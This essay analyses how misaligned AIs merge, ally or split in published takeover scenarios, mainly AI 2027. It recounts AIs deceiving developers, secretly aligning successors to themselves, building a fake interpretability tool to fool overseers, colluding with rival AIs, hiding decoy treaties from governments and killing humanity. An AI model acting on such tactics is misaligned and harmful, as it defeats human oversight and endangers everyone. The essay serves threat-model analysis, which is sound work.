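# Mergers and splits of misaligned AIs in published AI takeover narratives

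## What counts as one AI, a merger or a split

An AI takeover narrative is a published, step-by-step story of how AI systems could gain power that humans cannot take back. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In one of its two endings, rival American and Chinese AIs offer to end an arms race by giving way to a single successor that they design together. Both governments accept because they believe the new AI will serve their two countries, but it inherits the goals of the two AIs, and by mid-2030 it has killed nearly everyone.

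The misaligned AIs in these stories pursue goals other than those their developers intended. The number of AIs matters because it often changes during the story, and the humans' chances change with it. In *AI 2027*, while the American and Chinese AIs are still rivals, the Chinese AI is the only party that really understands what the American one is doing. It could in principle expose its rival, but it makes a deal instead.

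In the *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, from December 2025, the AI researcher uses "AI Monotheism" for the familiar story in which one AI improves itself, outgrows every other and takes everything, so that its alignment is almost all that matters. He calls a world with many AIs "AI Polytheism". The ending of *AI 2027* described above begins with several powerful AIs and finishes with one, and the interesting part is how that happens.

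### Weights, instances and collectives

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has the file can run a copy. Each running copy is called an instance. One file can support as many instances as there are chips to run them, and each instance works on its own task with its own information. In *AI 2027*, the fictional American company OpenBrain builds a model called Agent-3, whose file takes up around ten terabytes. OpenBrain runs 200,000 instances of Agent-3 and, a few months later, 300,000 instances of the next model, Agent-4, each running at about fifty times human thinking speed.

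Staff at OpenBrain get into the habit of saying "Agent-4 thinks that" when they mean all the instances together. Kokotajlo and colleagues do the same in their narration, call the whole group the collective, and defend the usage in a footnote. They argue that the collective is far more homogeneous than any human organisation and much less prone to internal factions. Individual instances do not mind being shut down, which happens constantly in ordinary research, and resisting would only slow the work. The collective as a whole, however, tries to preserve itself and to gain influence and resources, for much the same reasons that corporations and bureaucracies do.

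This is a claim about what training did to Agent-4's goals, and identical weights alone would not establish it. Suppose training had left each instance wanting its own copy to keep running. The weights would still be identical, but each instance's goal would be about a different copy, and the 300,000 goals would compete. A more familiar case is an assistant that tries to serve whoever gives it instructions. If one instance works for a buyer and another for the seller, two copies of the same model will bargain against each other. So one story can treat 300,000 copies as a single agent while another treats a similar group as many agents, depending on what each copy is assumed to want in the story.

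Whether copies act as one AI also depends on communication. In one ending of Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, the 400,000 instances of Agent-5, Agent-4's successor, share a memory bank and work as a "near-perfect hive mind". In the other, OpenBrain locks Agent-4's shared memory, and isolated copies contradict each other when researchers question them one by one. The copies still have the same goals, but they can no longer keep to one plan.

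We should therefore track the agent count, which is the number of separate goal-pursuing parties among the AIs in a story, however many instances each has. Even for Agent-4 the count is a judgment. According to the same footnote, "medium-sized subdivisions" of the collective also try to preserve themselves, which leaves room for factions that the story never develops. Counting is also a problem for present systems. In *Counting (on) large language models*, the philosophers Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) argue that much of the literature on language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, presupposes an answer to what makes something one model but lacks a framework for counting them. They propose a framework with four levels.

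### Merger, alliance, split and succession

In a merger, two or more agents become one agent whose goals reflect theirs. The standard example is the deal in *AI 2027*. Two AIs design a new one, Consensus-1, that pursues a compromise between their goals, and the two governments replace the chips the two AIs ran on.

Consensus-1 is also a joint successor, a new AI that several AIs design together to replace or bind them. A joint successor need not be a merger. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues say it could either carry out a compromise between both parties' interests or simply obey a treaty they have agreed on. An AI that enforces a treaty is more like a court with its own police force, and the parties can keep their own goals. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*, the AIs build the treaty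 kind. It polices a division of outer space among three AIs, which then separate.

Agents in an alliance cooperate but, unlike merged agents, remain separate and could part again. The American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* are allies in 2028, the year before they merge. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the two "aren't trivially allies" because their goals differ somewhat, so they have to work out an agreement to support each other against the humans.

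A split turns one agent into two or more whose goals or plans diverge. Agent-4's locked memory causes a mild split, since only the plans diverge. A split in goals would threaten the AI much more, for instance if its developers retrained some of the copies to prefer reporting the others.

In a succession, a later AI replaces an earlier one that helped design it. Agent-4, whose job at OpenBrain is to build the next model, secretly gives Agent-5 the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. The agent count can stay at one through a succession, provided the new AI really serves the old one.

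### Copies and company mergers

Copying an AI creates more instances but, at least at first, not more agents. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 leaks its own weights onto every platform it can reach, and more than a dozen governments start running it. Some of those governments are hostile to one another, yet when the AIs divide up space, Agent-4 takes a single share of 25 percent. The copies can count as one party because the scenario assumes that Agent-4 has perfected "goal guarding", the ability to resist its new owners' attempts to retrain its goals. Without that ability, each government might retrain its copy into a separate AI.

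The same scenario contains a case where copies diverge. Early in 2027, Chinese hackers steal the weights of Agent-2, and the Chinese company DeepCent retrains the model and renames it Deep-1. Meanwhile, OpenBrain turns its own Agent-2 into Agent-3, the predecessor of Agent-4. By the autumn, Deep-1 and Agent-4 meet as strangers, each wary of the other, although both descend from Agent-2. Months of separate training caused the split, since the theft itself only made a copy.

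Humans can also close or combine AI projects, and "merger" is a natural word for that too. In the 2026 scenario, Elaris Labs absorbs its competitor NeuroMorph. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40 percent of the new entity, its chief executive becomes president, and the firms keep Elaris's Elara-3 as their one flagship model. The number of leading AIs falls by one, but no AI takes part in the decision, and the scenario describes no blending of the two models' goals. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the US president uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20 to 50 percent. Here too, no AI takes on another's goals. Such consolidations still affect later deals among AIs because they determine which AIs remain and how strong each one is.

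### Does it make sense to count AIs at all?

Some people reject the question of what counts as one AI. They start from the observation that two people who work together already form a kind of agent, though not always a capable one. Suppose two highly capable AIs can communicate, and one wants paperclips while the other wants staples. Whatever strategy they settle on, a single AI would have chosen the same one if its utility function (a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, where the agent tries to maximize the expected number) combined theirs in the right way. If the pair agree to make some of each, so would one AI that valued both. If they toss a coin to decide which of them survives, a single AI with odd but possible preferences would also choose to toss the coin. On this view, "two AIs that can talk" and "one AI with a mixed goal" describe the same thing, and a merger changes only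 the implementation.

The argument is right that counting agents is unlike counting computers, but the phrase "the same strategy" is its weak point. The match holds under the conditions in which the pair struck their bargain, typically a rough balance of power, and may not hold when that balance shifts. A working test is whether the parties would act differently if one of them could get away with it. Suppose the paperclip AI could seize every factory at no risk. If it would do so, there were two agents all along, with a bargain between them. If it would keep making staples because it now wants staples too, there is one agent.

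The test sometimes classifies an event differently than the story does. When Deep-1 and Agent-4 join forces in the 2026 scenario, AI Futures Project describes "something akin to a 'corporate merger'", in which hundreds of thousands of instances of both AIs work side by side throughout DeepCent's systems. This is an alliance, though from outside it would look like one agent. According to the author's commentary, the best policy for each AI is to "cooperate while advantageous, then defect once I can unilaterally seize power", and at the end the two take separate shares of space. Consensus-1 in the race ending of *AI 2027* counts as a merger, because it holds both sets of goals and neither of the AIs that designed it is still running on the chips that matter.

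A defender of the objection can include the tipping point in the combined utility function, which would then favor equal numbers of paperclips and staples until the paperclip AI is strong enough, and only paperclips after that. But writing this function requires knowing what each AI wants and when each would turn on the other, so it still depends on treating them as two AIs. The count also matters for prediction, because the moment when one party gains a decisive lead is dangerous in an alliance but uneventful after a merger.

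The test is easiest to apply in fiction, where the writer can state what each AI would do. It is much harder to apply to real systems, because an AI that expects to be examined has a strong incentive to act as though it would stay loyal. The test also doesn't always give a clear answer. For example, a collective whose subdivisions would cheat each other over small things but never over large ones falls somewhere between one agent and several.

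### Five questions for each case

Once the parties are clear, five questions bring out what a given merger or split depends on.

1. How many agents are there before the change, and how many after? Neither the number of instances nor the number of companies settles this.
2. Who decides? AIs may strike the deal among themselves, humans may impose the change, or humans may sign an agreement whose real contents the AIs have already settled.
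3. What does each party gain over fighting? The answer needs some estimate of who would win and how much a fight would destroy. In the 2026 scenario Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of a successful takeover at 10 percent, which goes a long way to explain why they prefer to bargain.
4. How does each party check the other? An AI gains little from a promise if it cannot tell whether the other side is keeping it. Some deals rest on mutual dependence or on inspections. Others need a commitment mechanism, an arrangement that makes breaking the deal impossible or too costly.
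5. Do the original goals survive the change? A successor can fail its designers as easily as it can fail humans. Even after Consensus-1 is running on most of the world's chips, the AIs of the 2026 scenario are "fairly certain", and no more than that, that it will honour their bargain.

In a story, the author chooses the answers to the five questions. The most studied stories attract attention for their detail and influence, neither of which makes them likely. Without detail, nobody could ask the five questions, but every added step is one more thing that has to happen as described. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that "much of this is guesswork" and report that they explored many other branches. Other scenario writers say openly that they select for something besides likelihood. *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, presents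 them as chosen "not only for plausibility" but also to be diverse and to provoke thought.

The 2026 scenario is the clearest example. Its author thinks the AIs' deal could plausibly have collapsed into world war, but he followed the branch in which it holds "in large part because it is more tractable to model". He also took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so the two works are not independent predictions of it.

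## AI 2027, race ending: two rival AIs design one successor

The AI Futures Project, a research group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo had previously worked at OpenAI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a shorter forecast that anticipated $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had done AI safety research and founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material in a livelier style.

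Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, wargames in which people play governments, companies and AIs, and on comments from over 100 people. They first wrote the race ending, which seemed to them the most plausible continuation, and then the slowdown ending, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

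The merger belongs to the branch that AI 2027 presents as most plausible, but it comes late in the story, where the forecast is least certain. Through 2026 the forecast mostly extends trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From October 2027 it relies on guesses about the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans, which AI 2027 compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The merger happens about two years after that. Wargames can bring up options that a lone writer would miss, but how people play superintelligences is weak evidence of what superintelligences would do.

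In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been only their most likely year for AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across the board, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. A later date would not in itself change the merger, which depends on how far apart the American and Chinese AIs are when they start to bargain.

### How two AIs become one

The two endings diverge in October 2027. OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, which is secretly loyal to it and within months becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials.

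China, three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions in November in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the president that he should not stop while he is winning, and he agrees. The two countries sign a treaty in 2029, but the AIs propose its terms.

DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, enters the story in early 2028. It works out what Agent-5 is doing without secret evidence, because Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do if it had the chance. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the negotiation that follows in one sentence, mentioning the pact against the humans but none of its terms.

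The alliance's first project looks like an arms race. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to develop drones, advanced hypersonic missiles and the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises to deliver, within a few months, weapons that can withstand whatever China produces. The generals put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing, so each side's AI gains an army by presenting the other as a threat. Both countries also set up special economic zones where an AI plans production and the usual regulations do not apply. By the end of 2028, these zones produce a million robots a month.

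By 2029 America and China have swarms of lethal drones and new missiles, and the rest of the world is horrified. The two governments then agree to stop the buildup. Their agreement centres on a proposal from the AIs themselves to replace both of them with a new AI, Consensus-1, which would be programmed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two AIs design it together, along with the hardware it runs on. Under international monitoring, America replaces all the chips that ran Agent-5, and China replaces those that ran its own AI. The deal is a real compromise between the two AIs, neither of which wanted to fight the other.

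Consensus-1 then waits "unusually long (by human standards)" before it acts, because every month of peaceful expansion improves its odds. Most diseases become curable, people live on a generous basic income, and most of them think alignment has been solved. By early 2030 the robot economy has outgrown its zones and is starting to spread into land where people live. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the survivors.

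### Whose goals Consensus-1 carries

Agent-4 has what Kokotajlo and colleagues call a "confusing mess of drives and heuristics and ideals", roughly oriented towards doing impressive research, gaining knowledge and strengthening its own collective. It never works out which of these are its real goals. It gives Agent-5 the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4, rather than copying its own mix of drives. Consensus-1 serves Agent-5 and the Chinese equivalent, so through Agent-5 it also serves Agent-4, which OpenBrain superseded two years before the treaty.

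In the epilogue, the Earth's surface by 2035 is "Agent-4's version of utopia", a landscape of datacenters, laboratories and particle colliders. Bioengineered creatures, about as far from humans as corgis are from wolves, sit in office-like settings all day and approve of everything they see on their screens, because that satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

To pursue an aim defined by reference to Agent-4, Consensus-1 must either keep Agent-4's weights and let it run again or rely on some record of what Agent-4 wanted. AI 2027 does not specify which. The difference matters to Agent-5 because Consensus-1 would arguably have failed at its job if it kept building laboratories while Agent-4 sat in storage or no longer existed.

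The epilogue of AI 2027 doesn't show what DeepCent-2 got for its cooperation. A footnote says that DeepCent's counterpart of Agent-4 also has a place in the utopia and may have somewhat different drives, but adds, "we didn't go into details because it didn't seem important." The omission is reasonable as far as humans are concerned, because they are dead either way, but it leaves a gap in the account of the merger. An Earth remade to suit Agent-4 is what we would expect if Agent-5 had beaten DeepCent-2 outright.

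One defence of the omission is that the two AIs wanted much the same things. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, China steals the weights of the leading American AI, so the Chinese line may partly descend from OpenBrain's. If both AIs like laboratories, neither gives up much by compromising. But similar goals can still conflict. Two AIs that each want to strengthen their own collective compete for every chip, just as identical copies can conflict when each wants to keep itself running. The more of Agent-4's drives concern Agent-4 itself, the more there is to bargain over.

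### What has to be true for the deal to happen

Both AIs must be able to give a successor the goals they choose. The humans in the story lack this skill, but Agent-4 has it by late 2027 because it understands its own workings. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue in an appendix that once someone can reliably align a superintelligence to a company's written rules, aligning it to a treaty should be easy. They think the exchange will still be tricky, since each side has to make sure that the other is really replacing its AI. They propose replacing the chips on both sides at the same time, so that a side that cheats would have to fight both its rival and the converted part of its own hardware.

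The AIs also have to prefer a deal to a war, and Agent-5 is cautious enough to make this plausible. At the end of 2027 it could perhaps launch a coup, but it holds back because humans could probably still "pull the plug". A footnote explains that settling space a few years later would lose it only a tiny fraction of what it could ever reach, while a failed gamble could stop it for good. An AI that reasons this way would give up something to avoid a fight with a nuclear-armed state.

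No other AI helps design the successor, which is harder to accept. The other American companies start out three to nine months behind OpenBrain. The president shuts them down in the slowdown ending, but in the race ending he doesn't, and they just drop out of the story. Gatlen calls this inconsistent in a long forum response to *AI 2027*. Alexander had explained the missing companies by arguing that, at the pace he expects, even a short head start would leave rivals far behind in ability. Gatlen quotes this and asks why DeepCent is still a serious competitor while Anthropic and Google DeepMind are absent.

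Limiting the deal to two AIs is reasonable if bargaining power comes from the state that owns the datacenter. DeepCent has stolen weights, an army behind it, and a government that has pooled the country's best researchers and much of its computing power. No trailing American company has an army. But a third AI could threaten the deal without one. It could recognise Agent-5's behaviour as easily as DeepCent-2 did and tell people about it, so the two allies would have to include it or get rid of it. AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario dropped the assumption of a single dominant American company, because several seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of that year, and gave OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only one month behind.

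Finally, both governments have to accept the swap. This is surprising, because each hands its economy and weapons to an AI that its main enemy helped to design, and no official on either side can personally check the design. The General Secretary was also frightened by a case for misalignment that Chinese researchers made in 2027, and he has no obvious reason to have forgotten it. AI 2027 explains the governments' consent by noting that the people who must approve the treaty have relied on their AIs for advice for more than a year, and that the alternative is war. It also dates humans' last plausible chance of keeping control to December 2027. If so, a refusal would have delayed the allied AIs and deprived them of a convenient way to exchange the chips, but they would probably have kept control.

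### Why would Agent-5 concede anything?

AI 2027 describes DeepCent-2 as "mildly superhuman" in early 2028 and Agent-5 as "wildly superintelligent" by mid-2028. If the gap is that large, it is hard to see why Agent-5 would share the future when it could outwit DeepCent-2 and keep everything.

The two descriptions refer to different months, and by 2029 Kokotajlo and colleagues call both AIs superintelligences, so DeepCent-2 has presumably improved by the time of the treaty. Astral Codex Ten even describes China as maintaining "near-parity". But the thinking speeds in the scenario count against near-parity. Each instance of Agent-5 thinks about 200 times faster than a human, so a three-month lead is worth about fifty years of thought. Alexander's remark about small leads and big gaps applies here too.

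The scenario also gives examples of what a large lead can do. In 2027 the General Secretary realises that a sufficiently advanced AI could let America easily bring about regime change in China, and in the slowdown ending the American AI arranges a bloodless coup there. If Agent-5 could do the same in 2028, it could install a government that would switch DeepCent-2 off.

DeepCent-2 needs a threat that works even against a much smarter opponent. The obvious one is to tell humans that Agent-5 deceives its makers. In Washington this would sound like enemy propaganda, and people there already dismiss warnings about Agent-5 as conspiracy theories. Beijing would listen because its leaders already fear American AI, but it would soon start to wonder whether DeepCent-2 was deceiving it too. Carrying out the threat would therefore hurt DeepCent-2, so Agent-5 has reason to believe it only if DeepCent-2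 expects to lose everything otherwise.

Force would give DeepCent-2 a better threat. Gatlen suggests that it could get China to threaten American laboratories or bomb datacenters, or could convince the world that AI isn't worth the trouble and that both models should be shut down. DeepCent-2 could do this without outthinking Agent-5, because it would only have to influence a government that already has missiles, and datacenters are large, fixed targets.

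This threat gets weaker over time. AI 2027 imagines Agent-5 building, among other weapons, undersea drones that follow enemy nuclear submarines and can destroy them all at once. DeepCent-2 should therefore want a binding arrangement as early as possible, in 2028, before its rival's arsenal is ready. But the successor does not replace the two AIs until 2029. The Chinese half of the arms buildup may explain why DeepCent-2 can wait. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not say so explicitly, but the buildup gives DeepCent-2 an army with which to hold Agent-5 to the bargain, as well as giving both AIs power over humans.

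A large capability gap by itself shrinks the weaker AI's share of a deal without removing the reason to settle. Suppose Agent-5 thinks it has a 95 percent chance of beating DeepCent-2 and China, and expects to lose everything if it fails. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, a reliable deal that leaves it 97 percent of them is better than fighting. If its chance of winning is 99.9 percent, it has no reason to offer more than a thousandth. But a thousandth of everything a spacefaring civilisation could reach is an enormous gain for an AI that would otherwise get nothing.

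The merger could, however, be riskier for Agent-5 than war, because Agent-5 has to let itself be replaced by Consensus-1, a new AI that a rival helped to design. If Agent-5 sees a 1 percent chance that Consensus-1 will not honour Agent-4's interests and a 0.1 percent chance of losing a war, it should fight, however little DeepCent-2 asks for. The caution that explains why Agent-5 avoids war would then make it avoid the merger. The deal is therefore most plausible when the gap between the two AIs is moderate, with DeepCent-2 weak enough to accept a modest share but strong enough that fighting it would be riskier than building a successor with it.

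### Objections to the joint design

Gatlen thinks the AIs probably have incentives to cooperate but doubts that they could act on them. In the response, Gatlen gives a 69.9 percent probability that DeepCent-2 has enough influence over Agent-5 for both to prefer a contract to competition, assuming no practical obstacles to negotiation. Because of that assumption, the figure does not estimate how likely the merger is. Gatlen describes all the probabilities in the post as intuitions and admits to limited knowledge of verifiable contracts, so the figure is less precise than its decimal place suggests. The post's list of obstacles is more useful than its probabilities.

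The most serious problem is verification. If Agent-5 is much more capable, DeepCent-2 cannot easily tell whether a joint design contains a trick. Gatlen compares this to what economists call a lemons problem. Buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one offer a low price, so owners of good cars keep them off the market. Similarly, DeepCent-2 would demand a larger share to make up for the risk that Agent-5 is cheating, and Agent-5 might refuse.

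*AI 2027* supplies the best evidence for this objection. Agent-3 reads most of what Agent-4 writes but understands only some of it. Later, Agent-5 builds a fake interpretability tool, a program that supposedly reveals what a model is thinking. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. Stronger AIs repeatedly fool weaker overseers in this way, which is how they escape human control. The merger is a real compromise only if DeepCent-2 succeeds at the kind of checking that everyone else in the story fails at.

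DeepCent-2 has some advantages over OpenBrain's staff. It knows from the start that it is dealing with a schemer, and it can reject any component it does not understand, whereas OpenBrain was in a hurry and most of its leaders wanted to believe the good news. Agent-5 also has a reason to help. If it honestly wants the deal, it can propose a simpler design than it would otherwise choose, just as the owner of a good used car gains by letting the buyer's mechanic inspect it. Checking a design is also often easier than inventing one. These points are persuasive when the capability gap between the two AIs is modest, but if the gap is very large, DeepCent-2 could understand every part of the design and still miss what the parts do together, without any way of knowing it.

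Gatlen's next objection is that the AIs may be unable to extract and combine their values because, on this view, a model's values are bound up with its whole architecture and cannot simply be moved into another system. Gatlen gives 90.1 percent odds that Agent-5 would need more than a year, and possibly far longer, to extract and transplant its own values with over 99 percent accuracy. As an aid to intuition, and without measurements to support it, Gatlen supposes that the difficulty grows exponentially with model size, in which case a model twice as large could take orders of magnitude longer.

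The AIs may not need to extract anything, however. Agent-4 faced the same difficulty when it designed Agent-5 and avoided it by giving Agent-5 the aim of serving Agent-4, with "[d]etails to be figured out along the way". The two parents could likewise build Consensus-1 to serve both collectives, keep copies of both, and work out later what each really wants. They would still have to settle what Consensus-1 should do when the two conflict, but a rule for dividing resources is much easier to write down than a complete set of values, and easier for DeepCent-2 to check. Agent-5 is also a simpler case than Gatlen allows, since Agent-4 built it around one aim and much of it consists of readable, if very long and arcane, code. DeepCent-2's goals may be messier, and AI 2027 says little about them.

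Time is the weakest of these objections. Gatlen worries that a long negotiation and design effort would make human overseers suspicious, or give someone else time to build a more capable model. But the AIs have about a year between the first agreement in early 2028 and the treaty in 2029, which at Agent-5's speed is two centuries of thinking. They also hardly need to hide the work, because both governments have approved it, believing it to be a peace process. Factories still have to produce the new chips and officials still have to sign, however fast the AIs think. The worry about a more capable model is more serious, but it depends on another developer being close behind.

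### What else could have happened

If Agent-5 is as far ahead as the word "wildly" suggests, it would most naturally win outright. It would disable China's ability to strike back, remove DeepCent-2 and remake the Earth alone. Humans would meet the same fate, but only one AI would remain because it had eliminated the other. This version needs no joint design or verification, but Agent-5 would have to be very sure of its first strike, because DeepCent-2 is watching for one and could warn Beijing.

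A war could start even though neither AI wants one. Each has reasons to exaggerate its strength and hide its plans, so they could disagree about who would win and both reject a fair split. It is hard to judge how humans would fare. A war with these weapons could kill most people without either AI intending it, but a losing AI would have a strong reason to tell humans everything it knew about its rival, and humans have no better source of that information in the race ending.

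The remaining option is to continue the 2028 alliance. The two AIs would each keep their own datacenters and armies, rule jointly and divide up whatever they took. They would not need to trust a new AI or combine their values, but each would have to guard against the other indefinitely. If Agent-5 kept growing faster, DeepCent-2's position would get worse every year, giving it good reason to insist on something more binding while it still could. A successor that only enforces a treaty, like the one in AI Futures Project's later scenario, is an intermediate option, although DeepCent-2 would still have to check the enforcer's design.

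Kokotajlo has not committed to a single surviving AI. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he described a future "directed by the values of one to 10 minds". That range fits both Consensus-1 and an alliance of AIs that never merge.

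## AI 2027, slowdown ending: a treaty enforced by replacing the chips

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, only the Chinese AI is misaligned, whereas in the race ending both of the AIs that strike the deal are. The committee overseeing OpenBrain votes to slow down, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down after researchers catch it lying. It then builds a new series of models, beginning with Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read in plain English. By April 2028 Safer-4 is superintelligent and pursues the goals its developers intended. The American and Chinese AIs still design a joint successor called Consensus-1, but this time its job is to enforce a treaty.

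The slowdown ending is weaker evidence than the race ending about what rival AIs would do, because Kokotajlo and colleagues set out to write an ending in which humans stay in control. They also write in an appendix that it relies on optimistic assumptions about technical alignment.

### Fewer American projects

OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down, so in November 2027 the president negotiates with the heads of the other American AI companies. They agree not to resist a partial nationalisation and to accept token payments for their computing power, in return for joining the enlarged project's leadership. The president then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry for national defence, to merge the five trailing projects into OpenBrain, which ends up with half of the world's AI computing power. Another 20 percent is in America but stays outside the project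 because it sits in small clusters, runs critical services or would be too hard to secure.

The consolidation gives OpenBrain five times as much computing power as DeepCent. Without it, OpenBrain would have had only about twice as much, and five more American companies would have owned chips that a treaty had to cover. Each might also have had a model able to detect and expose the secret bargain. China had already pooled its research under DeepCent, so by 2028 two AIs can negotiate on behalf of the owners of well over half of the world's AI chips.

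The consolidation also changes who gives Safer-4 its orders. Five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, now sit on the Oversight Committee. Every member can read the logs of the others' conversations with the AI, so it would be hard for one member to arrange a private deal.

### The secret offer and the decoy

In December 2027, diplomats discuss a mutual slowdown without reaching an agreement. Engineers on both sides think technical checks could work, but neither government is convinced that the checks would guarantee the other's honesty.

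At a summit in June 2028, Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. The Americans offer to prove it if China hands over the model's weights, but China refuses, suspecting a trick. The Americans then offer tests designed by Safer-4 for the Chinese to run in their own datacenters. The Chinese tell older models to build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. When the American diplomats ask how long DeepCent-2 has run security in those datacenters, the conversation stalls.

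In July, DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without Beijing's knowledge. It deniably admits that it is completely misaligned, perhaps through euphemisms in public documents that only another superintelligence would understand. It wants power, computing resources and certain kinds of information, and it would gladly betray the Chinese population to get them. Safer-4 replies that its own alignment training worked and that it will one day help its American masters settle the universe.

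The two AIs divide space according to power, so Safer-4's side, which is stronger, gets most of the resources and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. According to a footnote, the exact split comes from something like a game-theoretic calculation. DeepCent-2 hardly cares what happens on Earth, so it also agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for an extra few percent of space. Both AIs gain from this trade and the Chinese government loses. Yet that government is DeepCent-2's main source of bargaining power, because the Americans are making the deal partly to avoid a war with China.

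Neither AI can show this agreement to Beijing, so they write a decoy for the public, a peace treaty that gives both governments practically everything they want. DeepCent-2 reports only the decoy to its leaders, while Safer-4 tells the White House everything. The White House can't do much with the information, because Beijing would take a warning about DeepCent-2 as enemy propaganda. A better lie detector wouldn't help, because China would distrust one built by American AIs and a Chinese one might be sabotaged.

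In the story, Safer-4's report is accurate, but the president cannot verify this directly. Chinese leaders also have an AI that passed its tests and argues persuasively for a treaty. Washington has better grounds for trust, because people could read Safer-2's reasoning and each model in the series helped check the next. But by April 2028 OpenBrain's researchers disagree about whether Safer-4 is aligned, and AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the argument for its safety. If the doubters were right, both governments would be reading decoys, as in the race ending.

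### How the chips enforce the deal

*Law-Following AI 3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that states will be very reluctant to sign a treaty with a state that cannot show that its AI agents will carry out orders to comply. DeepCent-2 and Safer-4 have a harder problem because neither trusts the other at all. Their solution has five steps.

1. They design Consensus-1 together. Its primary aim is to enforce the treaty, and this takes precedence over any later orders or attempts to retrain it.
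2. They design chips that can run only this AI and that show signs of tampering if anyone interferes with them.
3. Chip factories switch to the new design in August 2028.
4. Both countries replace their old chips gradually and at a matching pace, under international monitoring. They can begin with the most important chips, so that cheating becomes costly early on.
5. Once a supermajority of chips on both sides runs the new AI, a country that wants to attack the other must first win a civil war against its own machines.

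The plan does not require finding every chip. The swap takes several months, and in October the new chips are still a "significant minority" of the total. Both governments accept the swap partly because their AIs make a compelling case that the verification is reliable. This removes the political obstacle of the previous December, but the people persuaded cannot check the argument themselves.

### What happens to a side that defects

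In their appendix on coordination technology, Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a side that defects when 30 percent of its chips have been replaced. It would have to fight the replacement chips as well as its rival.

A simple formula makes the example more precise. Suppose that one side is r times as strong as its rival, that strength is proportional to chips, and that this side defects after replacing a fraction f of its chips. It keeps a strength of r(1 − f). Against it stand its rival, with a strength of 1, and its own converted chips, with a strength of rf. If the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two forces, they are:

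r(1 − f) / (1 + rf)

Odds of 4 mean four to one in the defector's favour. For two equal sides at 30 percent, the forces are 0.7 against 1.3, so the odds are about 0.54.

| Share of the defector's chips already replaced | Odds if the sides are equal | Odds if the defector is four times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 30% | 0.54 | 1.27 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.32 |

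This illustration shows why the supermajority matters, though it is not a forecast of a war. Once a country has replaced half of its chips, the new chips offset the old ones, and its rival's forces put it at a disadvantage. Even an enormously stronger country then has worse than even odds. After it has replaced two thirds, its odds are worse than one to two.

The formula also shows why dividing space in proportion to power helps. Odds of 4 equal an 80 percent chance of winning, and in this model the chance falls in a straight line, to 56 percent when the stronger side has replaced 30 percent of its chips. If the treaty promises that side 80 percent of space and it values resources in proportion to their quantity, fighting is never better than keeping the deal, and any damage from the war makes fighting worse. If the treaty instead split space equally, the stronger side would gain by attacking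 any time before it had replaced 37.5 percent of its chips. Dividing space by power therefore deters an attack in the early months, when too few chips have been replaced to deter one.

Replacing the chips in parallel matters for a similar reason, because a side that falls behind schedule keeps more of its own force. If that side had four times its rival's strength and had replaced only 10 percent of its chips, it would still have odds of about 2.6, however many chips its rival had replaced.

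The weakest assumption is that strength depends only on how many chips a side controls. Nuclear missiles don't need a datacenter, and a chip that runs air defences matters more than one that handles payrolls. The robot armies in the story depend partly on datacenters, because they can use the large models when connected to the internet but fall back on smaller onboard AIs when disconnected. Those onboard chips would be hard to bring under a treaty, since detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons faces severe political challenges (Harack 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance*). A defector that replaced the chips in its weapons last would therefore have better odds than the table suggests.

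### A hidden bias in Consensus-1

All of these figures assume that Consensus-1 is neutral. If it secretly favours the stronger side, that side keeps control of its own replaced chips and also gains its rival's. When the stronger side starts with r times its rival's strength and both countries have replaced a fraction f of their chips, its odds become (r + f) / (1 − f). If r is 4, the odds rise from 4 to about 6.1 at 30 percent replacement and to 9 at 50 percent. Replacement therefore makes the weaker side more vulnerable, although it would protect that side if Consensus-1 were neutral.

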